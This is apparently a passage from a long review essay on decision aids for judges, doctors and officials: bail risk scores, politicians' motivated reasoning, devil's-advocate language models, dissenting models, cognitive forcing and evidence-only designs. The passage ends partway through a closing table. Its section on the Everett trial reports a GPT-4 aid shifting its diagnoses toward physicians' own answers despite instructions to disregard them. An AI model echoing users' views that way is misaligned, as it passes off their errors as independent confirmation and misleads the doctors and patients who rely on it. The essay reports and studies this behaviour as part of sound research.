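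*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that decisions to require no money bail rose by 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants after the change. The new law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, so some of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself, for defendants near the cut-off.

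She also looked at people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, yet the share who received no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, because they could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this theory but don't prove it, since some judges may instead have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes.

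In Virginia, a separate risk score for sex offenders may have had a similar effect. Officials designed it to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, but sentences for sex offenders became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection if they wanted to be lenient.

In a 2024 version of her Kentucky study, Albright reports that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded to it less. She suggests that these judges may have expected less political protection from it.

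The change also had a modest effect on how many people left jail. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. This is compatible with Albright's larger figures, because a defendant who would have paid bail gets out whether or not the judge requires it.

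Judges can also use risk scores to justify harsh decisions. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts about hearings that usually last about five minutes. The judges cited scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions when they faced heavy caseloads, conflicting legal duties or public scrutiny. Esthappan also cites research on court officers who adjust the information they enter until the score matches their own assessment, which informally fits the aid to its user.

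Interviews can't show how often judges do this, and judges may not describe their own motives accurately. Still, the Kentucky evidence makes it more plausible that officials value advice partly for the protection it gives them.

Every recommendation contains a decision threshold. In Kentucky, the legislature set that threshold and could fairly take some of the blame for the results. If a judge set the threshold herself, a fitted aid would recommend what she already preferred, but the public might still mistake its advice for an outside opinion. A court that allowed this could at least publish the threshold with the decision and record who chose it.

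### Politicians and unwelcome evidence

Elected politicians decide what many public bodies are for, so their values have a legitimate place in policy. Those values become a problem when they change how politicians read the facts. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested for motivated reasoning in 954 Danish politicians. They asked the politicians which of two suppliers of a public service, such as a public and a private one, had performed better, and gave them figures that supported only one answer.

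Politicians were more likely to misread the figures when the right answer conflicted with their attitudes. *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, an Aarhus BSS article from the researchers' university, reports the same pattern for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and largely the same results among ordinary voters.

Baekgaard and colleagues found that the politicians relied more on their attitudes when they had more information. They had expected more evidence to reduce the bias, because at some point it should become too strong to dismiss. Christensen and Moynihan point out that people can play down whatever doesn't suit them. A longer list of figures may therefore just give them more to choose from.

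These experiments suggest a risk in aids whose priorities users can adjust, although they did not involve AI. A minister who disliked a recommendation could lower the weight on whichever measure counted against her preferred option and ask again. The new answer would look like a fresh analysis based on her values. She would find this harder if she had to set the weights before she knew which option they favoured. A chatbot also seems unlikely to correct a politician's bias just by supplying more facts.

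### When an institution chooses a model by its outlook

A government department may buy one language model for thousands of officials, so the department's choice of model can matter more than any one official's settings. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set conditions for the language models that US agencies buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and be ideologically neutral. Neutrality here means that developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the models' answers. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that can distort a model.

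The government's main argument was about accuracy. The order cited an AI model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. This concern is reasonable, because if a supplier hid a political slant in a model, every official who used it would receive slanted advice that neither they nor the voters had chosen.

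The order makes an exception for judgements that the user asks for or can readily see, so an official could still tell an approved model to argue from her own political outlook. The order limits what suppliers build into a model, but it does little to stop users from fitting it to their own values.

In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Under the order, suppliers can show they comply by disclosing information such as a model's standing instructions and test results, without handing over its internal parameters. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke the rules, the supplier may have to pay for removing the model.

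Critics doubted that the government would judge neutrality impartially. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the order an attempt at censorship. It argued that valuable federal contracts would push companies to change their models to suit the government's ideology and abandon work on reducing bias, which could make the models less accurate for everyone.

The critics have a point about incentives. A supplier that could lose a contract has reason to find out what the government considers neutral, and the government has political views. The rule against deliberate slant is easier to defend than the order's choice of example, because the rule would apply equally to a model that a supplier had tuned to flatter the administration.

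Removing deliberate slant would not make a model neutral about practical trade-offs, however. The tests on emergency triage showed that even a model nobody has fitted has a hidden cut-off. A model that helps officials detect benefit fraud must weigh missed fraud against false accusations. An agency could measure that weighting before buying the model and compare it with what the law requires. If its leaders instead rejected models until they found one that seemed unbiased to them, they might choose the one whose mistakes best matched their own.

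## Aids that argue the opposing case

A doctor or official who uses a decision aid fitted to her own values could also use software that generates arguments against her views. The idea comes from an old committee technique in which one member plays devil's advocate and argues against whatever the others favour.

In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, the management researcher Charles Schwenk concluded that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an unchallenged expert recommendation. But in a 2001 study by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, people who really disagreed prompted more and better ideas than appointed devil's advocates did. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2002 that real disagreement also did more than an appointed advocate to make groups look for information against their first choice.

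Staged dissent may be weaker than sincere dissent because people argue badly for views they don't hold. A colleague who sincerely objects has probably noticed something, but an appointed advocate would have objected anyway, so the objection alone is not evidence of a problem. The role can also be unpleasant, since the advocate may worry about being accepted by the group.

Software has no standing in a group to lose by disagreeing, and it can argue fluently for either side. But a model instructed to object is still arguing an assigned position, so its users have to judge each argument on its merits.

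### A devil's advocate for groups

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that played devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 online groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether real defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant read a short profile of the defendant, made a prediction and saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case by text chat, and the majority's final view became the group's decision.

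The researchers deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. In the test cases, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others.

In four of the five conditions, a second model, GPT-3.5, joined the chat as devil's advocate. It received the defendant's profile and the opinion it had to oppose, either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view. One version only posted three short criticisms at the start. The interactive version checked each message for analysis of the case that supported the opinion it had to oppose. When it found some, it challenged the participant's reasoning in a sentence or two. Participants could reply or ignore it.

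| What the devil's advocate opposed | When it objected | Result compared with groups that had no devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|
| RiskComp's prediction | At the start | Possibly more reliance on correct predictions |
| RiskComp's prediction | Throughout | Higher accuracy |
| The group's majority view | At the start | No clear effect |
| The group's majority view | Throughout | No clear effect |

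The gain in accuracy is weak evidence because it only just reached statistical significance, and with four versions compared to the same control group, one such result could be due to chance. None of the versions reliably reduced reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions, which is the main thing one would want a critic to do. The gain also came mostly from the kinds of defendants on whom RiskComp had been trained. One of the opening criticisms concerned whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. This was the right question, but GPT-3.5 couldn't answer it because it had no information about the training data.

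Groups with the most successful version of the devil's advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups without one, and enjoyed the process less. They had the highest accuracy of any condition but rated their own performance the lowest. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the control group. Some participants tired of repeated objections, and one suggested that the group "let the devil dance by its own".

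Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model may not have argued well enough to change a majority's mind, or that its challenges may have discouraged people from talking. A current model would probably argue better than GPT-3.5. That would help only if people became more responsive to its good objections than to its bad ones.

A devil's advocate may also help people who already disagree but are reluctant to say so. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied groups in which some members had less power than others. One junior participant said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another saw no point in the extra effort if the decision came out the same.

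*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways of helping junior members who disagree with their group. When the AI made its own counterarguments, the discussion became broader and the atmosphere improved. When it paraphrased junior members' opinions to keep them anonymous, those members often felt less safe and less satisfied. A member's sincere dissent may be more persuasive than counterarguments the AI generates, but voicing it through the AI can still expose that member.

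### Dissent from a second model

Software can come closer to sincere dissent if the objection comes from a model that has reached a different answer. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this with hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. They trained two different models on the same reviews to tell the two kinds apart. One was right 87% of the time and the other 79%, and the models disagreed on 10% of the reviews.

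The experiment used 20 of the reviews on which the models disagreed. The 178 participants judged whether each was real, with help from the more accurate model, which was wrong about 8 of the 20. One group saw only its prediction. A second group also saw highlighted words that supported the prediction. A third saw the same highlights, then the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. The fourth saw a single prediction with the evidence for and against it highlighted.

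Participants who saw the second model's opposing prediction followed the first model's wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw only supporting evidence, and less often than those who saw evidence for both sides from one model. A rival prediction therefore seems to have made people more cautious than a list of counterarguments did. It also lowered their trust in the AI.

But the participants' accuracy did not change significantly. Reingold and colleagues take this as a good sign, since accuracy should have fallen if people had merely become too sceptical. Yet if accuracy really stayed the same, a loss on the model's 12 right predictions must have cancelled any gain on its 8 wrong ones. To use invented figures, suppose participants first follow the model 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. After seeing the dissent, they follow it in 55% of the cases where it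 is wrong and 60% of those where it is right. They get an average of 10.8 reviews right both before and after seeing the dissent.

So dissent reduced overreliance, but it did not clearly help people decide. The researchers also say that one task cannot show how well the method works in general. A doctor might make better use of two competing arguments, because she knows more about her patients than the participants knew about fake reviews.

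### The judicial protocol

Federico Cabitza, a computer scientist in Milan, and his colleagues have tested a decision aid that gives doctors an argument for each of two diagnoses and recommends neither. *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) calls this design "Judicial AI" because the doctor hears both arguments and then rules between them.

In their study, eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays of the spine. After recording a diagnosis and how confident they were, they saw two activation maps, which are coloured overlays that highlight parts of an image. One map supported a diagnosis of fracture and the other supported a diagnosis of no fracture. The doctors could then change their diagnosis.

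*How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) found that accuracy was at least as good with the maps as without them. Experienced clinicians improved by about one standard deviation, while less experienced ones showed no significant gain. The paper suggests that comparing two explanations may have been too demanding for the less experienced doctors. Confidence also rose, especially on complex cases, and 57% of participants rated the support useful.

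The study had no group that received ordinary advice and none that looked at the X-rays again without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. With only 16 doctors, the difference between experienced and inexperienced ones is also uncertain.

*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, is a reason for caution about the rise in confidence. In it, 16 orthopaedists judged X-rays before and after seeing example cases for each possible diagnosis. They found the examples helpful, particularly if they had less experience, and became more confident, but their accuracy did not notably improve.

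The judicial protocol also raises a question of honesty. Fregosi writes that its justifications are designed to persuade and are "not necessarily factual". If the software makes the best case it can for both diagnoses, a convincing argument is weaker evidence that a diagnosis is right. The doctor also loses useful information if the aid has a well-founded estimate but doesn't show it. It would be safer for the aid to use only accurate statements about the patient in both arguments, and to indicate when one side has little support.

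*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a larger study that will compare this design with ordinary advice. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five written cases with a single recommendation, then five with two competing diagnoses. For some participants, one system offers both diagnoses, while for others two rival systems each defend one. Because everyone does the ordinary cases first, practice or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of the design. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the study in 2025.

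### The cost of constant objection

Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 of them right. An aid that always argues for the other answer will raise 80 wrong objections and 20 right ones. If she accepts a share r of the right objections and a share w of the wrong ones, her number of correct decisions will be

80 + 20r − 80w

She gains only if r is more than four times w. For example, if she accepts half of the right objections, she must accept fewer than one in eight of the wrong ones. Even if she accepts every right objection, she gains nothing once she accepts a quarter of the wrong ones.

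An aid that objects to every decision is less useful to better doctors, because more of its objections are wrong. If a doctor is right in 90 of 100 cases, the aid reduces her errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to accept a right objection as a wrong one. In general, this ratio must exceed her number of right decisions divided by her number of wrong ones.

Conditions in both experiments with laypeople were much more favourable to dissent. RiskComp was right in about 56% of the test cases and the main hotel-review model in 60%, so about four in ten objections to their predictions were justified. Someone who would otherwise have followed the hotel-review model would benefit from the objections if they accepted right ones more than one and a half times as readily as wrong ones. Even so, the evidence that decisions improved was weak.

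An aid that always objects also takes up the user's time. If the doctor spends two minutes on each objection, she will spend more than three hours on 100 cases to correct at most 20 mistakes. She may well stop reading the objections before she gets through them all.

### Selective objection

An aid can instead make its own judgement and object only when it disagrees with the doctor. The table compares the aid that always objects with the two aids from the earlier example of overlapping errors. Each of those two is right in 80 of 100 cases. The last column assumes that the doctor accepts half of the right objections and a tenth of the wrong ones.

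| Aid | Right objections | Wrong objections | Chance that an objection is right | Net gain in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 20 | 80 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Makes independent errors | 16 | 16 | 50% | 6.4 |
| Shares 15 of the doctor's errors | 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.0 |

Either selective aid improves the doctor's accuracy if she is any better than chance at telling good objections from bad ones. But an aid can correct her only when it is right and she is wrong, so the one that shares most of her errors can help only a little, and one that shared all 20 could not help at all.

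Training a model to disagree more does not solve this problem. Reingold and colleagues tried it by penalising a second model whenever it agreed with the first. Their results imply that an ordinary second model would raise about nine objections per 100 reviews, of which about five would be right. With the strongest penalty, it would raise about 17, but only four would be right, because the extra disagreement came from the second model making more mistakes.

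Another method gave the second model extra training on the reviews that the first model had got wrong. Objections rose from about 9 to about 15 per 100 reviews, and correct objections rose from about 3 to about 5. This worked somewhat better because the training focused on the first model's errors, but it also produced more wrong objections.

An aid could also use a profile of the user to argue against the user's likely answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes an aid that works out its own answer, predicts the answer a person is likely to give, and explains why its own is better. A hospital with a model fitted to a doctor's past decisions could use it to predict her mistakes and challenge them instead of repeating them.

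Other designs ask the user directly for their decision. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026), a review of 113 papers on decisions made with language models, reports that when a model is meant to offer counterarguments, the system usually records the user's decision and passes it to the model. This tells the model what to argue against, but it can also draw the model towards the user's answer, as Lopez and colleagues found.

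In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 physicians, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed complex written kidney cases. Just over half the physicians then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. The suggestions were fixed in advance, so a physician's mistake could not influence them.

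The correct diagnosis was among the physicians' top three in 57.5% of cases with GPT-5's help and 37.2% without it. When a physician was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the physician corrected the answer in 85 of 178 cases, or 48%. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. However, the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the result doesn't measure how often physicians give in to a wrong objection.

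The argument that an aid should agree with confident users to earn their trust held in the earlier example only if the doctor accepted fewer than about one in seven correct objections. These physicians accepted 48%, though many of them may have been unsure of their first answer. They might also accept fewer correct objections from an aid that always objected, because they would soon learn that most of its objections were wrong.

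A large trial with real patients has also tested selective objection. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a language model called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow mark offers advice that the clinician can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can keep the original decision. The developers tuned the alerts during testing because clinicians may ignore an aid that interrupts them too often.

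*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the trial, in which 103 clinicians worked with or without AI Consult and saw 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the aid and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the aid, but this could be due to chance. Reviewers found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the records of clinicians who used the aid.

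Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of these objections mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts thought the clinician's response was justified in just 28%. Better alerts would do little to fix this. The clinics would need to find out why clinicians often acted on only part of good advice. The reasons might be practical, such as the cost of a test.

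### Objecting to facts, values or the decision

An aid can object to different parts of a decision. Dr Lind treats patients whose risk is above 10%, but she underestimates the risk in young patients by half, so she might send home a young patient whose true risk is 15%. The aid could dispute her facts by showing that the risk is 15%, not 7.5%, or dispute her values by arguing that her threshold is too high or too low. It could also accept her threshold and argue against her decision, because a 15% risk is above it.

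That last objection often depends on a fact, as it does here. But the objection could also help a doctor who estimated the risk correctly and failed to apply her own threshold, perhaps because she was tired or the patient seemed well.

The experiments with defendants, hotel reviews and X-rays tested objections about facts, since each question had a right answer that did not depend on anyone's values. The trial with kidney cases did too. AI Consult's alerts concerned both diagnosis and treatment, so some may have involved values, but its trial did not separate these alerts from the others.

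In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a model helps a group choose between job applicants by arguing for a rival to the current favourite. The choice depends on values, but the model is instructed to stick to factual differences, invent nothing and avoid saying which qualities matter more. In principle, this leaves the group to decide how much each quality matters, but a model that mentions one applicant's experience and leaves out another's qualifications has already influenced what the group thinks about.

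None of these experiments tested an aid that challenged its user's values. Two of the earlier studies come closest to testing an aid that accepts those values but argues for a different decision. Park and colleagues found that laypeople often preferred such an adviser. In the stock experiment, personalised arguments moved people towards whichever ranking the researchers had assigned. Neither study showed that people decided better as a result.

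Arguments that appeal to a doctor's values could therefore make her more receptive to bad objections as well as good ones. If they increased her acceptance of every objection by 10 percentage points, then with the constant objector she would correct 2 more mistakes per 100 cases and make 8 new ones. With the independent aid that is right 80% of the time, she would make as many new mistakes as she corrected. If that aid were right 90% of the time, it would raise 18 right objections and 8 wrong ones per 100 cases, and she would make about one more correct decision overall.

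## Aids that speak second or withhold a verdict

If a doctor and a decision aid each assess a case before seeing the other's answer, she can find out where they disagree without having the aid argue against her. Neither answer will have influenced the other, so the disagreements will be real. Some designs go further and give her evidence without recommending a decision.

### Recording a judgement first

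In the simplest arrangement, the doctor records her own answer before she sees the aid's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Doctors already used others, such as checklists and pauses to rule out a second diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. From photographs of meals, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice.

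When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its advice immediately, 27% with a forcing design, and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

But overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Participants apparently lost most of that gain on the other meals, presumably because forcing also made them less willing to take good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer works better than a short wait.

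Experts who answer before seeing an AI's advice may also become more reluctant to take it. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, describe a study of 19 radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues. Radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, and found it less helpful, than those who saw its answer alongside the X-ray. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite this study and a similar one as evidence that experts who answer first use AI advice less, even when the AI is more accurate.

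Whether that reluctance helps depends on how accurate the aid is. The earlier doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases. An independent aid that is right in 90 raises 18 right objections and 8 wrong ones. If recording her answer first makes the doctor accept 40% of all objections instead of 60%, her net gain falls from 6 correct decisions to 4. If the aid is right in only 70 cases, it raises 14 right objections and 24 wrong ones, and the same reluctance cuts her net loss from 6 to 4. With a good aid, recording her answer first helps only if it makes her better at telling right objections from wrong ones.

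Recording an answer could also strengthen her commitment to it, because changing it would mean admitting a mistake. It also gives her a definite view for the aid to confirm, and Rosbach and colleagues found signs that pathologists gave an AI's advice more weight when it was close to their own estimate. However, physicians in the kidney trial recorded a diagnosis first and still corrected nearly half of their mistakes when GPT-5 was right.

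Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which studies defences against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a milder version of this pattern. When the AI was wrong, both groups got better at picking out the ingredient, but only those who enjoy effortful thinking became significantly better at getting the whole answer right.

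*AI Watchdog* also cites research showing that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Forcing a pause may have a similar limit, since it gives a doctor time to think but not necessarily a quick way to check the advice.

Designers have since adapted cognitive forcing to language models. Chappidi and colleagues describe measures that have people read, highlight or formulate something themselves before relying on a model. They note that designers usually add such steps to an existing interface instead of building the interface around them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends the idea to AI-assisted writing and warns that too much disruption can reduce performance and trust.

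### Keeping the doctor's opinion from the model

If a doctor records her answer before consulting the aid, the aid can't influence her initial judgement. But if she then gives her answer to a language model, her answer may influence the model's answer. Everett and colleagues tested both orders, doctor first and model first, in their trial of a customised GPT-4.

The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven gave each case to the AI and saw its analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a table showing which diagnoses came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each.

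| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered, then consulted the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the initial answers of the 43 physicians who later consulted the AI, so some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

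The AI was better at these cases than the physicians were on their own, so the trial favored physicians who deferred to it. The result seems to count against recording an answer first, but it doesn't show which order would have been better if the AI had often been wrong.

The AI's answers also moved towards the physicians' when it saw them, despite its instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them and 3% of the time if it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Nearly all the physicians said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. For some of those who answered first, the added confidence probably came from the AI repeating their own opinions.

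So neither group reliably got two independent opinions. A better design would send the model only the case, save its answer, and compare it with the doctor's in a separate step. The trial with GPT-5 came closer to this because its researchers had generated the suggestions in advance, but it had no step that listed agreements and disagreements.

It is unclear how much that list helps. An earlier trial used the same cases with an unmodified model and found no significant benefit, and Everett and colleagues credit their customised design for the improvement. But 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the later ones. The comparison step was also missing from 10% of cases where the physician answered first. When it did appear, the model that critiqued the two opinions had written one of them, so its critique was not independent.

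### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes evaluative AI, a decision aid that usually makes no recommendation. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always recommends a decision and defends it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks cognitive forcing only makes Bluster pause before speaking.

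His main example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The aid highlights the three most likely, and the doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The aid lists the evidence for it, including the lesion's location and bleeding, and the evidence against it, including the lesion's asymmetric shape and itchiness. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis or decide. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this kind for skin cancer images.

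This design gives the case for and against whichever diagnosis the doctor chooses, whereas the judicial protocol argues for each diagnosis. Miller supports it with a study of trainee anaesthetists. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. If this holds more widely, an aid can let doctors form a first impression, as long as it gets them to test it.

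Le and colleagues built a version that measures how strongly each finding supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

Suppose bleeding occurs in 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 20% of other lesions. The ratio is 3, so its logarithm, the weight, is positive and bleeding counts in favour of the diagnosis. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against the diagnosis. The calculation doesn't depend on how bad anyone thinks it is to miss a cancer.

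In their main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose houses for which the model was right half the time.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Its recommendation and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, but no recommendation | 54% | 41% |
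| Evidence about all three prices, but no recommendation | 53% | 24% |

Participants who saw evidence about all three prices also made slightly more accurate judgements than the other groups and took no longer. However, the model was wrong half the time, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Suppose people rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates when the model was right 90% of the time. Out of every 100 answers, those who saw evidence about all three prices would then reject about 6 more right ones than those who saw a recommendation, and avoid only about 2 more wrong ones. The recommendation would be the better design if the model were right more than about 76% of the time.

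Withholding the recommendation also didn't stop people from relying on the model. People can still work out the recommendation by adding up the evidence. For one house, the evidence pointed to a medium price although the true price was high. In a smaller follow-up experiment, everyone who saw the evidence about all three prices chose medium.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that recommendations can change how much evidence people require. In the study, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was similar in every group, but people who received recommendations said yes on weaker evidence than people who worked alone. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those who worked alone. Participants who knew more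 about the task were better at it, but their knowledge did not protect them from the shift.

A recommendation may therefore change a person's decision threshold even if it leaves her accuracy unchanged. This is not necessarily harmful, since people without AI were very reluctant to say yes. The evidence-only group's threshold moved in the same direction, about half as far as that of the group given bare recommendations, so showing only evidence may have a small effect too.

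### Reading only the evidence one likes

A doctor with confirmation bias could use evaluative AI to look up only the evidence that supports her view. Kornowicz (2024) partly tested this in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asking 375 people to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on details such as age and education. One group of 91 could click separate buttons to see the evidence for and against. Of these, 63% opened both sides for all four strangers, and people usually opened the second side within seconds of the first.

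So most people did not read only one side, but they had no reason to care whether a stranger was well paid. In Hart and colleagues' review, the preference for agreeable information was about twice as strong on issues linked to people's values. The task also had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. In Miller's example, though, a doctor who never selects melanoma could miss the evidence for it. Someone who reads both sides may still look for flaws in only one.

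The design did not improve accuracy either. The group with the buttons had an average error of 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without AI and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences could be due to chance. Miller co-authored both experiments with more favourable results, so independent tests would be valuable.

An aid could instead display both sides and the main alternatives automatically. Users would lose some of the control that Miller considers a strength of his design, but that control also lets a biased user avoid unwelcome evidence. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who saw both sides automatically had an average error of 0.19 and took about 5 seconds longer than people given the buttons. Chance could explain the differences between the two groups in both error and time.

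### Time and acceptance

People usually take longer to decide when an aid speaks second or withholds its verdict. Benk and Miller's participants spent 49 seconds on each decision when they explored the evidence themselves, compared with 29 seconds when they received a bare recommendation. Over 100 decisions, that difference adds up to more than half an hour. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case, although that difference could be due to chance.

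People may also dislike the designs that protect them from the AI's mistakes. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to choose an aid by its users' ratings.

Bach and colleagues studied these objections at a Danish hospital, where ophthalmologists used an AI to screen photographs of diabetic patients' eyes. It marked images green, yellow or red according to how many lesions it found. When all ten of a patient's images were green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15, saving well over a minute per patient. But the AI could detect only two signs of diabetic eye disease, and one doctor recalled a large tumour in an image it had marked green.

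The researchers showed six ophthalmologists a prototype that hid the AI's markings until they had entered a diagnosis. If a doctor reported an abnormality, the prototype prompted her to justify it in writing. If she reported none but the AI had found one, the prototype showed her the AI's finding.

Three of the doctors expected these measures to make their diagnoses more accurate but slower, while the other three doubted that their accuracy could improve. Four thought the alert about a possible missed abnormality would be the most useful. Most said that the AI would seem to be fact-checking them, which some welcomed. One sceptic compared this to a janitor lecturing an executive. The researchers suggest using such measures periodically instead of for every patient. They did not test whether the measures improved diagnosis.

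One weakness of the prototype was that it offered reassurance when a doctor who had missed a tumour would most need a reason to look again. If neither the doctor nor the AI found anything, a banner stated that the AI had found no lesions of the two kinds it could detect. The researchers included the banner because doctors found such agreement comforting. The prototype also did not require doctors to justify a diagnosis of "nothing wrong".

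*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) warns that advice may be superfluous if it appears after a doctor has entered an order. An aid that gives advice after the doctor has formed her own judgment therefore has to do so before she acts on it.

Clinicians may still welcome an aid that they can check against their own judgement. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) followed a Norwegian team whose AI estimated infants' risk of cerebral palsy from short videos. To protect the nine infants in the test, the team showed clinicians the estimate only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The clinicians came to trust the system once a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. This shows that clinicians can accept seeing an aid's estimate after they decide, but agreement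 with their own assessments is an unreliable test of its accuracy, because an aid that shares their mistakes will pass more easily.

### Using these designs with a fitted aid

All of these designs can work with an aid fitted only to a doctor's values, but they lose much of their benefit with an aid that has copied her mistakes. Recording her answer first would not make the second kind of aid disagree with her more often, so in the earlier example of overlapping errors, it would still confirm 15 of her 20 mistakes.

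| Design | Bias it mainly addresses | What can go wrong if the aid has learned from her past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor records her answer first | Automation bias | The aid confirms mistakes that they share |
| The model doesn't see her answer | Sycophancy | The model infers her likely answer from her profile |
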